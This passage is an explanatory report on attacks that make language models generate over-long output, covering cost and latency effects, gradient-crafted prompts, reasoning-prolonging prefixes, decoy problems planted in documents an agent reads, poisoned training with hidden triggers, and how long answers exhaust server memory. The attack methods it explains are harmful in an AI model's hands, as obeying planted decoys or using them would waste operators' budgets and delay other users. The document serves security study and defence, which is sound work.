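# How over-long generation threatens the availability of language-model services and devices

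## What is a resource-exhaustion attack on a language model?

A resource-exhaustion attack makes a computer system spend so much time, memory or money on part of its work that too little remains for the rest. The most direct way to do this to a large language model, a program that answers requests by predicting how text should continue, is to make its answers long. The model then uses more processor time and costs more to run than the task requires, while everyone else who depends on the same hardware waits. Security engineers usually classify attacks by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Resource exhaustion damages availability. The attacker doesn't have to extract a secret or a forbidden answer, so the output may be harmless.

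### How a model produces an answer

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the rest one by one. Each decoding step gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the serving software picks a token and appends it to the text before the next step. Since each step needs the result of the previous one, an answer of 8,000 tokens ordinarily takes about 8,000 passes through the model. Extra hardware can make each pass faster, but the passes still have to happen in sequence.

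The model generates text until it produces the end-of-sequence token, a vocabulary item that marks the end of an answer, so the length of a response is not set in advance. The probability of that token at each step depends on all the text so far, including the prompt, so an input can delay it. As a safeguard, the operator sets an output cap, the largest number of tokens the service allows in one response. The cap applies whatever the text contains, but it has to be high enough for the longest answer a legitimate user might need, and an attacker can still make responses run to that limit.

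### What a long answer costs

The total cost of a request is the cost of prefill plus the sum of the costs of the decoding steps. For a prompt of *n* tokens and an answer that takes *T* decoding steps:

$$C = C_{\text{prefill}}(n) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} c(n+t)$$

Here *c*(*n* + *t*) is the cost of one step when the context, meaning the prompt and the answer so far, holds *n* + *t* tokens. Part of that cost is the same every time, because each new token has to pass through all the layers of the model. Another part grows. The model relates the new token to every earlier one, and the server keeps intermediate results for all of them in memory (the KV cache). If the growing part is proportional to the length of the context, then *c* = *a* + *b*(*n* + *t*), and the sum becomes

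$$aT + b\left(nT + \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\right)$$

The last term rises with the square of the answer's length. For example, if the prompt has 500 tokens, *a* is 1 unit and *b* is one ten-thousandth of a unit, a 200-step answer takes about 212 units of computation. An 8,000-step answer is 40 times as long but takes about 11,600 units, roughly 55 times as much computation.

The ratio depends on the model and the hardware, but commercial prices follow the same pattern. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues published in March 2026, compiled the prices of 15 commercial models. For every model, output tokens cost between three and about eight times as much as input tokens. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI charged $15 per million output tokens for contexts under 272,000 tokens and $22.50 above that. Prices also reflect margins and competition, so they are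 only indirect evidence of cost.

### Measuring the delay

Engineers use several measures to describe the speed of a language-model service, and the timeline below applies them to two requests. The numbers are invented for a server that handles one request at a time and, on a generous assumption, has decoding steps that do not slow down as the context grows.

| | Ordinary answer (201 tokens) | Over-long answer (8,001 tokens) |
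|---|---|---|
| Request sent | 0.0 s | 0.0 s |
| First token arrives | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Interval between later tokens | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |
| Last token arrives | 4.4 s | 160.4 s |
| Requests completed per minute | 13.6 | 0.37 |
| Tokens produced per second | 46 | 50 |

Time to first token is the wait between sending the request and receiving the first token of the answer, 0.4 seconds in both columns. Time per output token is the average interval between tokens after that. End-to-end latency is the time from sending the request to receiving the last token, and it is the only one of these delays that differs between the two requests. Throughput is the amount of work the system completes per unit of time. It falls by a factor of 36 when measured in requests, but rises slightly when measured in tokens because the server spends less of its time on prefill, so the server would look busy and healthy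 to an operator who monitors only tokens per second.

Averages can hide the damage too, so operators also track P99 latency, the delay that 99% of requests stay below. Suppose 20 requests in 1,000 produce over-long answers without delaying any others. The mean latency rises from 4.4 to 7.5 seconds, which operators may not notice, while P99 rises to 160.4 seconds. With only 5 such requests in 1,000, P99 stays at 4.4 seconds and doesn't reflect them.

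### Few requests, each of them expensive

In a classic network flood, an attacker uses many machines to send one server more messages than it can handle. Each message takes little work to process, so defenders count messages and block the addresses that send too many. An attack that uses over-long generation needs far fewer requests. In the timeline above, one short prompt occupies the server for as long as 36 ordinary requests would, and an attacker who sent one such prompt every three minutes would keep the machine busy almost 90% of the time. The figures would differ for real servers, which work on many requests at once, but an attacker sending so few requests would still fall well under a per-minute limit.

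OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software security risks, makes this imbalance central to its 2026 guidance. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP as saying that attackers can trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". The imbalance can also build up over a conversation in which no single message stands out. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* quotes an OWASP example in which the growing context raises the cost of a turn from roughly $0.001 at the start to about $0.50 by turn 100, with every request within its individual limit.

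The two kinds of attack overlap. An attacker can send many requests that each use a lot of resources, and OWASP's lists put simple floods of input under the same heading as resource-intensive queries.

### Who causes the excess, and who bears the harm

The most obvious attacker is a hostile user. *LLM04*, an entry in OWASP's 2023–24 list for language-model applications, describes an attacker who repeatedly sends a hosted model difficult requests that take a lot of computation, which worsens service for other users and raises the host's bills. Zhang and colleagues add that the sender could be a competing provider.

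How precisely an attacker can target a model depends on their access to it. A white-box attacker can inspect the model's weights, the numbers set in training, and calculate which changes to a prompt make the end-of-sequence token less likely. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs and has to search by trial and error. Most of the research uses white-box methods, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and closed commercial services are correspondingly harder to study. Much of the published evidence therefore applies more directly to models whose weights are public. Companies that host such models are less protected than they may appear, because an attacker can download the same weights and prepare the prompt in advance.

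The person who sends the request may also be innocent, because the attack can come from a polluted document, which is a web page, search result or file whose text makes the model do much more work when it reads it. In one of OWASP's scenarios from 2023–24, a tool built on a language model is researching a harmless question when it reads a page that leads it to request many more pages. The security company Forcepoint simulated a similar attack in 2026 on a research agent, a program in which a model carries out a task over several steps and calls other software. According to SC Media, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10 after reading a poisoned source, while an agent with a call budget and other limits stopped after one call and $0.02. Forcepoint chose both the 500-call ceiling and the price per call, and it had not yet seen a real case of this kind.

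Untrusted intermediaries are harder for the user to notice. A plug-in or relay service between the user and the model can add hidden instructions to an ordinary request, and the user sees only a slow answer and a larger bill. Zhang and colleagues also consider an attack by the provider itself, which charges by the token and deliberately builds its system to be wordy so that customers pay more.

An attacker may also have tampered with the model itself. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that manipulate the input of a finished model from attacks that corrupt the model during training or before deployment. A corrupted model can behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the input, so an operator who downloads a model from a stranger takes on a risk that they cannot detect by inspecting users.

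Over-long generation can also happen without an attacker. Models built to reason at length before they answer can produce long and repetitive reasoning on a sum as simple as 2 + 3, an example that Zhang and colleagues take from earlier research. The load on the server is the same whether or not anyone intended it, so intent matters much less for deciding how much capacity to keep in reserve than for deciding whom to block.

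An attack can harm up to three parties. The requester waits longer and, if the service charges by the token, pays more. Other users of the same hardware may also wait longer, even if their own requests are ordinary. The operator serves fewer customers with the same machines and may face a ruinous usage bill even if the service stays up, which is known as denial of wallet. On an edge device, such as a phone or a robot that runs the model locally, the requester and the operator are often the same person, and the harm is a late task or a drained battery.

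### Overthinking and unbounded drift

A long report may be what the user wanted, so length alone does not show that something has gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore classify excessive generation by whether the text still fits the original task and whether generation is still progressing controllably towards an end.

An overthinking model gives an answer that stays on the subject and would end by itself, but contains far more explanation, checking or description than the task can use. In unbounded drift, the output strays from the subject or would not end by itself, and often both. Typical cases are a phrase that repeats endlessly, reasoning that keeps returning to its starting point, and a group of agents whose messages keep triggering more messages from one another. An endless description of a picture counts as drift even if every sentence is about the picture, because it would not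 end by itself.

Drift tends to run until it hits the output cap or another external limit, so it uses roughly as many resources as the operator allows. It is also comparatively easy to recognise when it is repetitive. Overthinking usually stops short of the cap and reads like careful work, so calling it excessive requires judging how much the task needed. An answer can begin as overthinking and turn into drift, in which case the survey classifies it by the mechanism that mainly keeps it going.

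### From sponge examples to OWASP's list

The idea predates today's chatbots. In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov and colleagues looked for inputs that would increase a neural network's energy use or response time. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues credit them with introducing availability to a field that had previously studied integrity and confidentiality. They also report that, in one case study, Shumailov's team slowed Microsoft Azure's translation service by a factor of 6,000. That figure comes from one service at one time and does not predict the effect on a current model.

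Some early sponge inputs for image networks worked by reducing the number of zeros that efficient hardware could skip in the network's internal calculations, rather than by lengthening the output. Attacks that delay the end of the output became prominent in machine translation. Zhang and colleagues trace them to TranSlowDown (2021) and NMTSloth (2022), in which tiny changes to a sentence delayed the end-of-sentence token until the translation approached its maximum length. Current attacks on language models also work by delaying the end of the output.

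OWASP's 2023–24 list for language-model applications ranked "Model Denial of Service" fourth. The 2025 edition moved the entry to tenth and renamed it *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. It covers any application that lets users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", and the risks it names include economic loss and model theft as well as denial of service. The new entry is much broader than availability and includes copying a model's behaviour through thousands of ordinary queries, even if this doesn't delay other users.

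OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its LLM Top 10 on 3 August 2026, in which Unbounded Consumption keeps its name and rises from tenth place to sixth. Invicti, which sells security software, describes the new text as a shift from denial of service towards cost asymmetry, with explicit attention to reasoning models. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), a vote among practitioners carried 75% of the weight in the ranking and data from 6,639 recorded incidents carried the remaining 25%, and the practitioners' votes moved this entry up. The higher rank therefore shows that people who build and defend these systems worry more about exhausted resources and budgets than they did a year earlier, but it does not establish that such incidents have become more common.

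## What makes a model write far more than the task needs?

Anything that keeps the end-of-sequence token improbable makes an answer longer. If *h*ₜ is the probability of the token at step *t*, the chance that the answer is still running after *T* steps is

$$(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T)$$

If a model had the same probability *h* of ending its answer at every step, the average answer would be 1/*h* tokens long, or 200 tokens if *h* were 1 in 200. For an answer to have an even chance of passing 8,000 tokens, *h* would have to drop to about 1 in 11,500. In practice, the probability is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and jumps when the answer is complete, and one large jump is usually enough to end it. Over-long generation therefore requires thousands of steps without such a jump, which can result from a pointless request, a calculated prompt, a planted puzzle, tampered training data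 or repetition.

### Tasks with no sensible end

The simplest way to get a long answer is to ask for one, but this worked badly when Gao, Pang and colleagues tested it in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024). They wrote 125 plain instructions of five kinds (repeating a phrase, extending a recursive pattern, counting, writing a long article and writing source code), specifying between 1,000 and 16,000 repetitions, words or lines. Most of the seven models refused or stopped early, and average outputs stayed under 2,000 tokens, even though the output limits were much higher, up to 16,384 tokens for the models with public weights.

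Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* that asking a model for longer output could make it write less. Samantha, a model tuned for conversation, averaged 82 tokens on prompts with such a request and 232 on ordinary ones.

In research on newer models, however, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that an attacker often doesn't need the mathematically calculated prompts that earlier research concentrated on. For *NaturalSloth*, they collected instructions that read like normal requests but set impractical and meaningless tasks. People wrote the first examples, and a group of cooperating language models expanded them into a larger and more varied set. The instructions consistently caused excessive generation in a wide range of open and proprietary models, and worked even better when combined with jailbreaks, which are wordings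 that get a model to ignore its restrictions. *BenchOverflow* (2026) also studies plain-text requests, and notes that a long answer can be harmless on its own while many together exhaust a budget.

These findings are compatible with those from 2024, because the tasks and models differ. Many older models could not sustain a long answer even when a user asked for one. Developers have since trained models to reason at length and write long programs, which probably also makes them more likely to continue a pointless task.

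### Making the end improbable

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate a prompt instead of guessing one. The attacker uses the gradient, which shows how a small change to each number in the input would raise or lower a chosen quantity. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts, so the attacker has to use the gradient to choose promising replacement tokens, then test them.

In an early example, Geiping, Stein and colleagues lengthened LLaMA-2 chat's answers by getting it to repeat itself (*Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, 2024). They considered suppressing the end-of-sequence token directly, but had more success searching for a 64-token prompt that made the model likely to start its answer with the same greeting 24 times in a row. Once the model had begun to repeat itself, it tended to continue, and its average response rose from 128 tokens to 6,019.

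Dong and colleagues again targeted the end-of-sequence token. Their method, Engorgio, keeps a set of weights over the whole vocabulary for every position in the text, so each position holds a blend of tokens that can change smoothly. It then adjusts the blends to reduce both the probability of the end-of-sequence token and the model's error in predicting the text as a whole. The probability is added up over all positions because nobody can predict where the model would otherwise have stopped. The prediction error matters because the attacker sends only the opening, 32 tokens by default, and relies on the model to produce the rest of the planned text. The blends usually settle on one prompt within 300 rounds.

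The team tested 13 models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The table gives average lengths in tokens, including the prompt, for four of them.

| Model | Length limit | Ordinary prompts | Engorgio prompts | Engorgio runs that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 2,048 | 622 | 2,019 | 95% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,024 | 819 | 1,024 | 100% |
| Samantha | 4,096 | 314 | 3,952 | 95% |
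| Vicuna | 1,024 | 313 | 789 | 60% |

LLaMA-2-7B reached the 1,024-token limit in 69% of runs on ordinary prompts, so an attack could add little to its output. The large relative increases in length come from models tuned to follow instructions, which normally answer briefly.

Those multiples also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. StableLM ran to the length limit in 98% of cases at a temperature of 0.1 but in only 33% at 0.7, because a few unlikely tokens could divert the text towards an ending. Putting a plain-language request for length before the calculated prompt raised the 0.7 figure to 83%. Users of commercial interfaces can often set the temperature themselves, so an attacker may be able to choose one that suits the prompt.

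Dong and colleagues also attacked a copy of StableLM that they ran on rented Hugging Face servers. One attacker among ten users, or five among a hundred, considerably increased the delay for everyone else. The other users' requests waited longer in the queue, but the server processed them as quickly as before once it started on them.

### Keeping a reasoning model in doubt

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. In ordinary use, their predictions become more certain towards the end, as the text narrows to one solution. In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this pattern on several sets of problems and designed an attack to disrupt it.

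Miao and colleagues' attack puts a calculated prefix of about 20 tokens in front of a normal question. The prefix makes the model likely to open its reasoning with a short phrase of doubt, which leads to more checking and more alternatives. They chose a short phrase because long targets are hard to hit. A vocabulary of *V* tokens allows *V*ᴸ possible texts of length *L*, and a single stray token can ruin a long target. A phrase of doubt also resembles what reasoning models already write, so the search does not have to move the model far from its usual output.

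A model could still recover after the opening, so the search has two further aims. It increases the attention that later text pays to the opening phrase, particularly after words such as "wait" and "however", where reasoning tends to branch. It also spreads the model's predictions over more tokens. The reason for the second aim follows from how a model turns raw scores into probabilities. At any step,

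$$\log h_t = \Delta_t - H_t$$

where Δₜ is the amount by which the raw score of the end-of-sequence token exceeds the probability-weighted average score, and *H*ₜ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the predictions are. If Δₜ stays the same, a rise in entropy lowers the chance of stopping.

Miao and colleagues use this to derive a minimum for the expected length of the answer:

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \ge p\left[M + \frac{1-(1-q)^R}{q}\right]$$

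Here *p* is the probability that the model writes the phrase of doubt, *M* is the length of the phrase, *R* is the number of tokens left before the cap, and *q* is the highest chance of stopping at any later step. Suppose the prefix works half the time, the phrase has 10 tokens, the cap is 16,384 and *q* is 1 in 10,000. The expected length is then at least 4,000 tokens. The formula does not show whether any prefix can achieve such a low *q*. To connect the formula to their search, Miao and colleagues assume that more attention to the phrase lowers the score of the end-of-sequence token. Their evidence is correlational, since successful attacks showed higher attention than failed ones. The opening phrase seems to account for most of the length. Without the other two aims, the attack still produced an average of 8,088 tokens on a small model, compared with 13,346 for the full method.

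An attacker can also prolong reasoning without any calculated text. OverThink, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2025, plants a decoy problem in material that the model will read, so the model works on the decoy as well as the user's question. This method suits the polluted documents and web pages described earlier because the attacker never has to contact the service. ExtendAttack, also from 2025, rewrites some of the characters in the question itself as numerical codes, which the model has to decode before it can answer.

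Miao and colleagues ran most of these methods on three newer reasoning models with a cap of 16,384 tokens. The models were R1-7b (a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1), QwQ-32b, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The table shows average output in tokens on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems.

| Method | R1-7b | QwQ-32b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 424 | 991 | 253 |
| Plain request for exhaustive detail | 884 | 2,634 | 1,055 |
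| Repeated greeting (Geiping and colleagues) | 1,159 | 829 | 364 |
| Engorgio | 569 | 1,450 | 850 |
| OverThink, longest of four variants | 851 | 2,314 | 859 |
| Chatter Attack, black-box | 7,847 | 3,150 | 1,183 |
| Chatter Attack, white-box | 13,346 | 3,298 | 1,980 |

The attacks from 2024 still have some effect, but much less than they had on older models. In these tests, Engorgio made answers 1.3 to 3.4 times as long, compared with as much as almost 13 times before, and the repeated greeting made QwQ-32b's answers shorter. However, the original Engorgio prompts stood alone, while in these tests the model also had a real question to answer, which gives it a natural place to stop. The testers were also presenting a rival method.

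A plain request for detail produced longer answers than Engorgio or OverThink on all three models, which supports the argument of *NaturalSloth*. But on harder problems from the MATH-500 set, the best variant of OverThink produced longer answers than the plain request on every model.

Chatter Attack's headline result, a 31.5-fold increase, comes from the smallest model and the easiest problems. On QwQ-32b, the increase was 3.3-fold. Miao and colleagues also say the attack is less effective on conversational models that do not write out their reasoning.

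Users may lose the answer as well as time. R1-7b solved 92.5% of the MATH-500 problems without an attack but only 16.4% under the white-box Chatter Attack, mainly because its reasoning hit the cap before it reached a result. OverThink can be harder for users to notice. On GSM8K, R1-7b still answered more than 90% of questions correctly under every variant, so users would usually see a correct answer that arrived late and cost more.

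### Teaching a model not to stop

How long a model can write depends partly on the examples it was trained on. Dong and colleagues suggest this is one reason it is hard to make instruction-tuned models write long outputs. Alpaca's developers, for instance, cut training examples off at 512 tokens, which may have taught the model to give short answers.

An attacker with access to the training data can exploit the same dependence. After finding that plain instructions rarely produced more than 2,000 tokens, Gao and colleagues added overly long examples to the data used to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose). Lengthening the poisoned examples of repetition made the model's answers to repetition requests longer. Its answers to the other four kinds of request kept their usual length, so a buyer who tested the model on articles or program code would not notice the change.

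These measurements date from 2024 and are weak evidence of how much a poisoned model would write today. Researchers have since applied the idea to reasoning models. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists two attacks from 2025, BadReasoner and BadThink, in which a hidden trigger sets off excessive reasoning. It also describes BitHydra, which requires no training and instead changes individual bits of the stored weights. This takes far deeper access than a user or even a data supplier normally has.

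### Why loops sustain themselves

Several of these attacks end in a loop, and loops also occur by accident. Loops persist because a language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, including its own output. Once a phrase has appeared twice, a third occurrence becomes more likely, and a fourth more likely still. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which the probability of identical text rose rapidly once repetition began.

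A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model has an even chance of leaving the loop after each repetition. Every loop will then end sooner or later, usually within a few rounds. Now suppose that the chance of leaving starts at one half but halves with every repetition, to a quarter, an eighth and so on. The probability of staying in the loop forever is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{8}\right)\cdots \approx 0.29$$

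So about 29% of such loops would continue until the output cap or another external limit stopped them, and most of the others would end in the first few rounds. These numbers are invented, but Dong and colleagues saw Engorgio's outputs cluster at the same two extremes, short answers and answers at the limit.

Induction heads are part of the explanation. An attention head is a part of the model that identifies which earlier tokens are relevant to the next one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. If the text contains "the red door" and the model has just written "the red", an induction head makes "door" more likely. This helps keep names and terms consistent, but in a loop the head always finds a match, and every repetition adds another one.

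Other components strengthen the effect. Zhang and colleagues review research reporting that some neurons in a model's middle layers detect repeated patterns, while neurons in higher layers amplify the copying. These neurons often act on signals from induction heads. Another study in the survey treats repetition as a fallback when no continuation is clearly plausible, because earlier text offers a safe prediction. That would help explain why confusing prompts can cause loops as well as very short replies.

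More random sampling can shorten these outputs. When Miao and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, the average output of R1-7b under attack fell from 14,984 tokens to 8,356, because the model more often picked a token that led away from its circular reasoning. The shorter outputs were still about 20 times the model's normal length.

Under Chatter Attack, a model reasons in circles, deriving the same point again and again in different wording. Zhang and colleagues report that RECUR, a 2026 study, also found reasoning models stuck in repeated cycles of reflection. It is unclear whether induction heads explain these cycles, because most research on the mechanisms has looked at literal repetition in ordinary text models.

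### Comparing the causes

| Cause | Access the attacker needs | Preparation | Transfer between models | What a defender might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impractical instruction | An ordinary account | Almost none | Broad | A readable but pointless request |
| Engorgio prompt | Model weights | Up to 300 rounds of calculation | Not yet well studied | An incoherent prompt |
| Chatter Attack prefix | Model weights, or many queries | 3,000 rounds with weights | Partial | An incoherent prefix, then plausible reasoning |
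| OverThink decoy | A document that the model will read | A hand-written or machine-written problem | Uneven | An unrelated problem in the source text |
| Poisoned training | Training data | Long examples and a training run | Unnecessary, since every copy is affected | Little until the right request arrives |

Preparing an attack takes little effort compared with the damage it does, because an attacker can reuse a successful prompt many times. Preparation doesn't always require access to the model's weights. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) optimised prompts with black-box access alone, and *Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) expanded ordinary questions into trees of sub-questions. The black-box version of Chatter Attack builds a statistical model of which prefixes have worked and uses it to choose the next one to try. However, its score still includes token probabilities,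 which not every commercial service reveals.

Prefixes lengthen answers less on other models than on the ones they were prepared on. When Miao and colleagues prepared prefixes on gpt-oss-20b and sent them to OpenAI's o3, its answers on GSM8K grew from 363 to 798 tokens. Prefixes from R1-7b lengthened the full DeepSeek-R1's answers from 854 to 1,060 tokens, but the margins of error overlap.

Searching directly against the target model increased output more. The black-box attack raised the output of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, from 240 to 2,860 tokens on GSM8K. On three much harder sets of tasks, where normal answers were already long, the increase was 2.6 to 3.2 times. Large recent models are therefore still vulnerable, at least to an attacker who can afford to query them repeatedly.

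A calculated prompt usually looks like nonsense, so a defender can check how improbable the input is as ordinary language. Dong and colleagues found that such a filter also rejected too many legitimate requests, whose wording varies widely. In tests by Miao and colleagues, it stopped only some of the attacks. Fluent instructions, like those Chen and colleagues collected, are even harder to detect this way.

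Checking the output is also difficult. A detector for literal repetition caught fewer than 5% of the Chatter Attack responses because the wording kept changing. Miao and colleagues then used another language model to judge whether the reasoning was excessive, but it missed up to 65.6% of the attacks. The judge also needed the completed reasoning, and by then the attack had used 10,000 to 15,000 tokens on average.

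## How does one long answer delay or block other requests?

How much a long answer harms other users depends on how the server divides its hardware among requests. It can process them one at a time, in fixed groups, or in a group that requests can join and leave after every token. The table shows how each method affects a short request that arrives 10 seconds after a long one has started. It uses the invented server from the earlier timeline, where an ordinary answer takes 4.4 seconds and an over-long one takes 160.4.

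| Method | Wait before processing | First token arrives | Last token arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | 150.4 s | 150.8 s | 154.8 s |
| Static batches | 150.4 s | 150.8 s | 154.8 s |
| Continuous batching | Under 0.02 s | About 0.4 s | About 4.4 s |

The second row assumes that the next batch contains only short requests. The third assumes that the server has free memory and that sharing doesn't slow it down, and long answers can undermine both assumptions.

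### One request at a time

The simplest server finishes each request before it starts the next. If requests arrive at random and the server takes them in order, queueing theory gives the mean wait before processing starts:

$$W = \frac{\lambda E[S^2]}{2(1-\rho)}, \qquad \rho = \lambda E[S]$$

Here λ is the arrival rate, *S* is the service time (how long the server spends on a request), *E* stands for an average, and ρ is the share of time the server is busy. ρ must be below 1, because otherwise work arrives faster than the server can finish it and the queue grows without end.

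The formula adds two kinds of waiting. A new request first waits for the server to finish its current request. A request that takes *S* seconds delays those that arrive during that time by *S*/2 seconds on average, so its contribution is proportional to *S*². Averaged over all arrivals, including those that find the server idle, this part of the wait is λ*E*[*S*²]/2. The new request then waits for the requests already in the queue. There are λ*W* of them on average, and each takes *E*[*S*] seconds on average, which adds ρ*W*. Therefore *W* = λ*E*[*S*²]/2 + ρ*W*, which rearranges to the formula above.

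Suppose that one request arrives every 20 seconds on average and each takes exactly 10 seconds. The server is busy half the time, and the mean wait is

$$W = \frac{0.05 \times 100}{2 \times 0.5} = 5 \text{ seconds}$$

Now suppose that 5% of the requests take 100 seconds instead. The average service time rises only from 10 to 14.5 seconds, but the average of its square rises from 100 to 595:

$$W = \frac{0.05 \times 595}{2 \times (1-0.725)} \approx 54 \text{ seconds}$$

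The mean wait is almost 11 times as long, mostly because the requests vary so much in duration. If every request took 14.5 seconds, the server would have the same amount of work, but the mean wait would be only 19 seconds. Long requests are rare, but each lasts so long that a quarter of new requests arrive while one is in progress, with an average of 50 seconds left.

Because of the squared term, the mean wait also depends heavily on how long the longest requests take. If they took 50 seconds instead of 100, the mean wait would drop from 54 seconds to about 14. If they still took 100 seconds but made up 10% of the traffic, the mean wait would be about nine minutes. Above roughly 11%, requests would arrive faster than the server could process them.

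The formula gives long-run averages for random arrivals. An attacker can choose when to send requests, and several long ones in quick succession would make people wait much longer than it predicts. But the formula fits the experiment by Dong and colleagues on rented servers, in which only the wait in the queue grew. A long request can delay others by holding up the queue, even if it doesn't slow the processor.

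### Static batches

A server that handles one request at a time also wastes much of its hardware. At every decoding step, the processor reads all the model's weights from memory to produce a single token. Gordic explains in *Inside vLLM* that the speed of these reads limits decoding more than the speed of the arithmetic does. If the server works on 16 requests together, it reads the weights once per step and uses them for all 16. As long as the requests are short, it produces 16 tokens in little more time than it needs for one.

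In static batching, the server collects a group of requests, runs them together and admits no others until the last one has finished. A long answer therefore delays everyone who arrives while the batch is running. It also delays the other requests in the batch if the software returns all the answers together. On the invented server, answers that take 4.4 seconds to generate would then arrive after 160.4 seconds.

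In larger batches, an over-long answer delays more people. If 5% of requests are over-long and each batch holds 16, a short request has a 54% chance of sharing its batch with at least one. With batches of 32, the chance is 80%. The hardware is also mostly idle while the over-long answer finishes. In a batch of 15 ordinary answers and one over-long one, the 16 places are in use for only 9% of the total time on average, because 15 of them are empty after the first few seconds.

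In the classic form of head-of-line blocking, a request at the front of a queue cannot start and delays every request behind it. The server has enough computing power for the next request, but its batching rules prevent that request from joining the batch.

### Continuous batching

Continuous batching lets requests join and leave the running group after any decoding step, so a short request can start beside a long one and finish long before it. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Orca, an earlier research system.

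vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, schedules its work in this way. Its scheduler keeps a queue of waiting requests and a group of running ones, and it chooses the work for each step as follows:

1. It gives every running request its next token, provided that there is memory to store the results.
2. It uses the rest of the step's token budget, a limit on how many tokens the server processes at once, to read the prompts of waiting requests.
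3. After the step, it removes any request that has produced the end-of-sequence token or reached its limit, and frees its memory.

vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* adds that the software cuts a prompt into chunks if it does not fit into the budget. A very long prompt therefore takes several steps to read, and running requests continue to receive tokens in between.

Under these rules, a long answer occupies one place in the running group while other requests start and finish. Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks which only lengthen the output mostly slow the attacker's own requests.

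The group of requests that run together has a maximum size, and enough long answers could occupy every place. But this usually takes many requests. According to *vLLM V1 Scheduling and Memory Management* (2025), a model with 8 billion parameters on an A100 data-centre card often reaches its full speed with 128 to 256 requests running together. Long answers can fill the memory with far fewer requests.

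### How a handful of answers can fill the memory

The KV cache stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token so far, so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them at every step. Computing time can be reassigned at each step, but a request keeps its space in the cache until it finishes, and it takes up more space with every token.

For a standard model, the memory needed per token is

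$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{KV heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

The 2 stands for keys and values. A KV head is a part of a layer that stores its own set of both, and the head size is how many numbers each set contains. For Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8.2 billion parameters, the configuration from Qwen lists 36 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 128. At 16-bit precision, each number takes 2 bytes:

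$$2 \times 36 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 147{,}456 \text{ bytes}$$

Each token therefore needs about 147 kB of memory. The model's 32 attention heads share the 8 sets of keys and values. If each head had its own set, each token would need four times as much.

Wang and colleagues ran this model on a 48 GB card and let the software use 90% of the card's memory, or 43.2 GB. The weights take up about 16.4 GB at the same precision. The remaining 26.8 GB has room for roughly 180,000 tokens, counting both prompts and answers. That is enough for about 360 requests of 500 tokens each, or for 5 requests of 32,768 tokens plus about 32 of the 500-token requests.

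The calculation leaves out several things, most of which reduce the capacity:

- The model also needs working memory for the results it calculates during a step. SGLang's *hyperparameter tuning*, a guide to another open-source serving program, says that 5 to 8 GB is typically enough. If all of that came out of the 26.8 GB, the cache would hold only 127,000 to 148,000 tokens, or 3 or 4 of the long requests. To find the true figure, vLLM makes a trial run when it starts and measures how much memory is left, as Gordic describes.
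- The software hands out memory in blocks, by default for 16 tokens each. A 500-token request takes 32 blocks, enough for 512 tokens, so about 351 such requests would fit instead of 360.
- Requests that begin with the same text, such as an operator's standard instructions, can share the blocks for that part. This makes room for more of them.

Memory use per token varies by model, and an operator can reduce it by storing the cache at lower precision. But the ratio of memory use between short and long requests would stay about the same, as long as the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text.

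A long answer also occupies memory for longer. Suppose two requests each have a 300-token prompt, but one gets a 200-token answer and the other runs until the prompt and answer total 32,768 tokens. The second answer is 162 times as long, but its request uses about 6,700 times as much memory when we add up the tokens held at every step. The computation for a long answer grows in the same squared way. This growth explains why a few long requests can delay or block many others. Li and colleagues report that five attack prompts a minute could exhaust the memory of a private server with 16 accelerators.

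### Slower steps for every running request

A long answer starts to slow other requests well before the memory is full. At each decoding step, the processor reads the model's weights and the cached keys and values of every running request. All the running requests receive their next token when the step ends, so a user with a 500-token conversation also waits while the processor reads the cache for another user's 30,000 tokens.

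The table shows estimates of this effect for Qwen3-8B, assuming the card reads 860 GB per second, roughly the rated speed of the L40S that Wang and colleagues used. The times are minimums because they leave out the time for arithmetic and assume the card always reads at full speed.

| Tokens in the cache | Data read per step | Minimum time per step | Minimum time for 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
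| Almost none | 16.4 GB | 19 ms | 3.8 s |
| 60,000 | 25.2 GB | 29 ms | 5.9 s |
| 120,000 | 34.1 GB | 40 ms | 7.9 s |
| 180,000 | 42.9 GB | 50 ms | 10.0 s |

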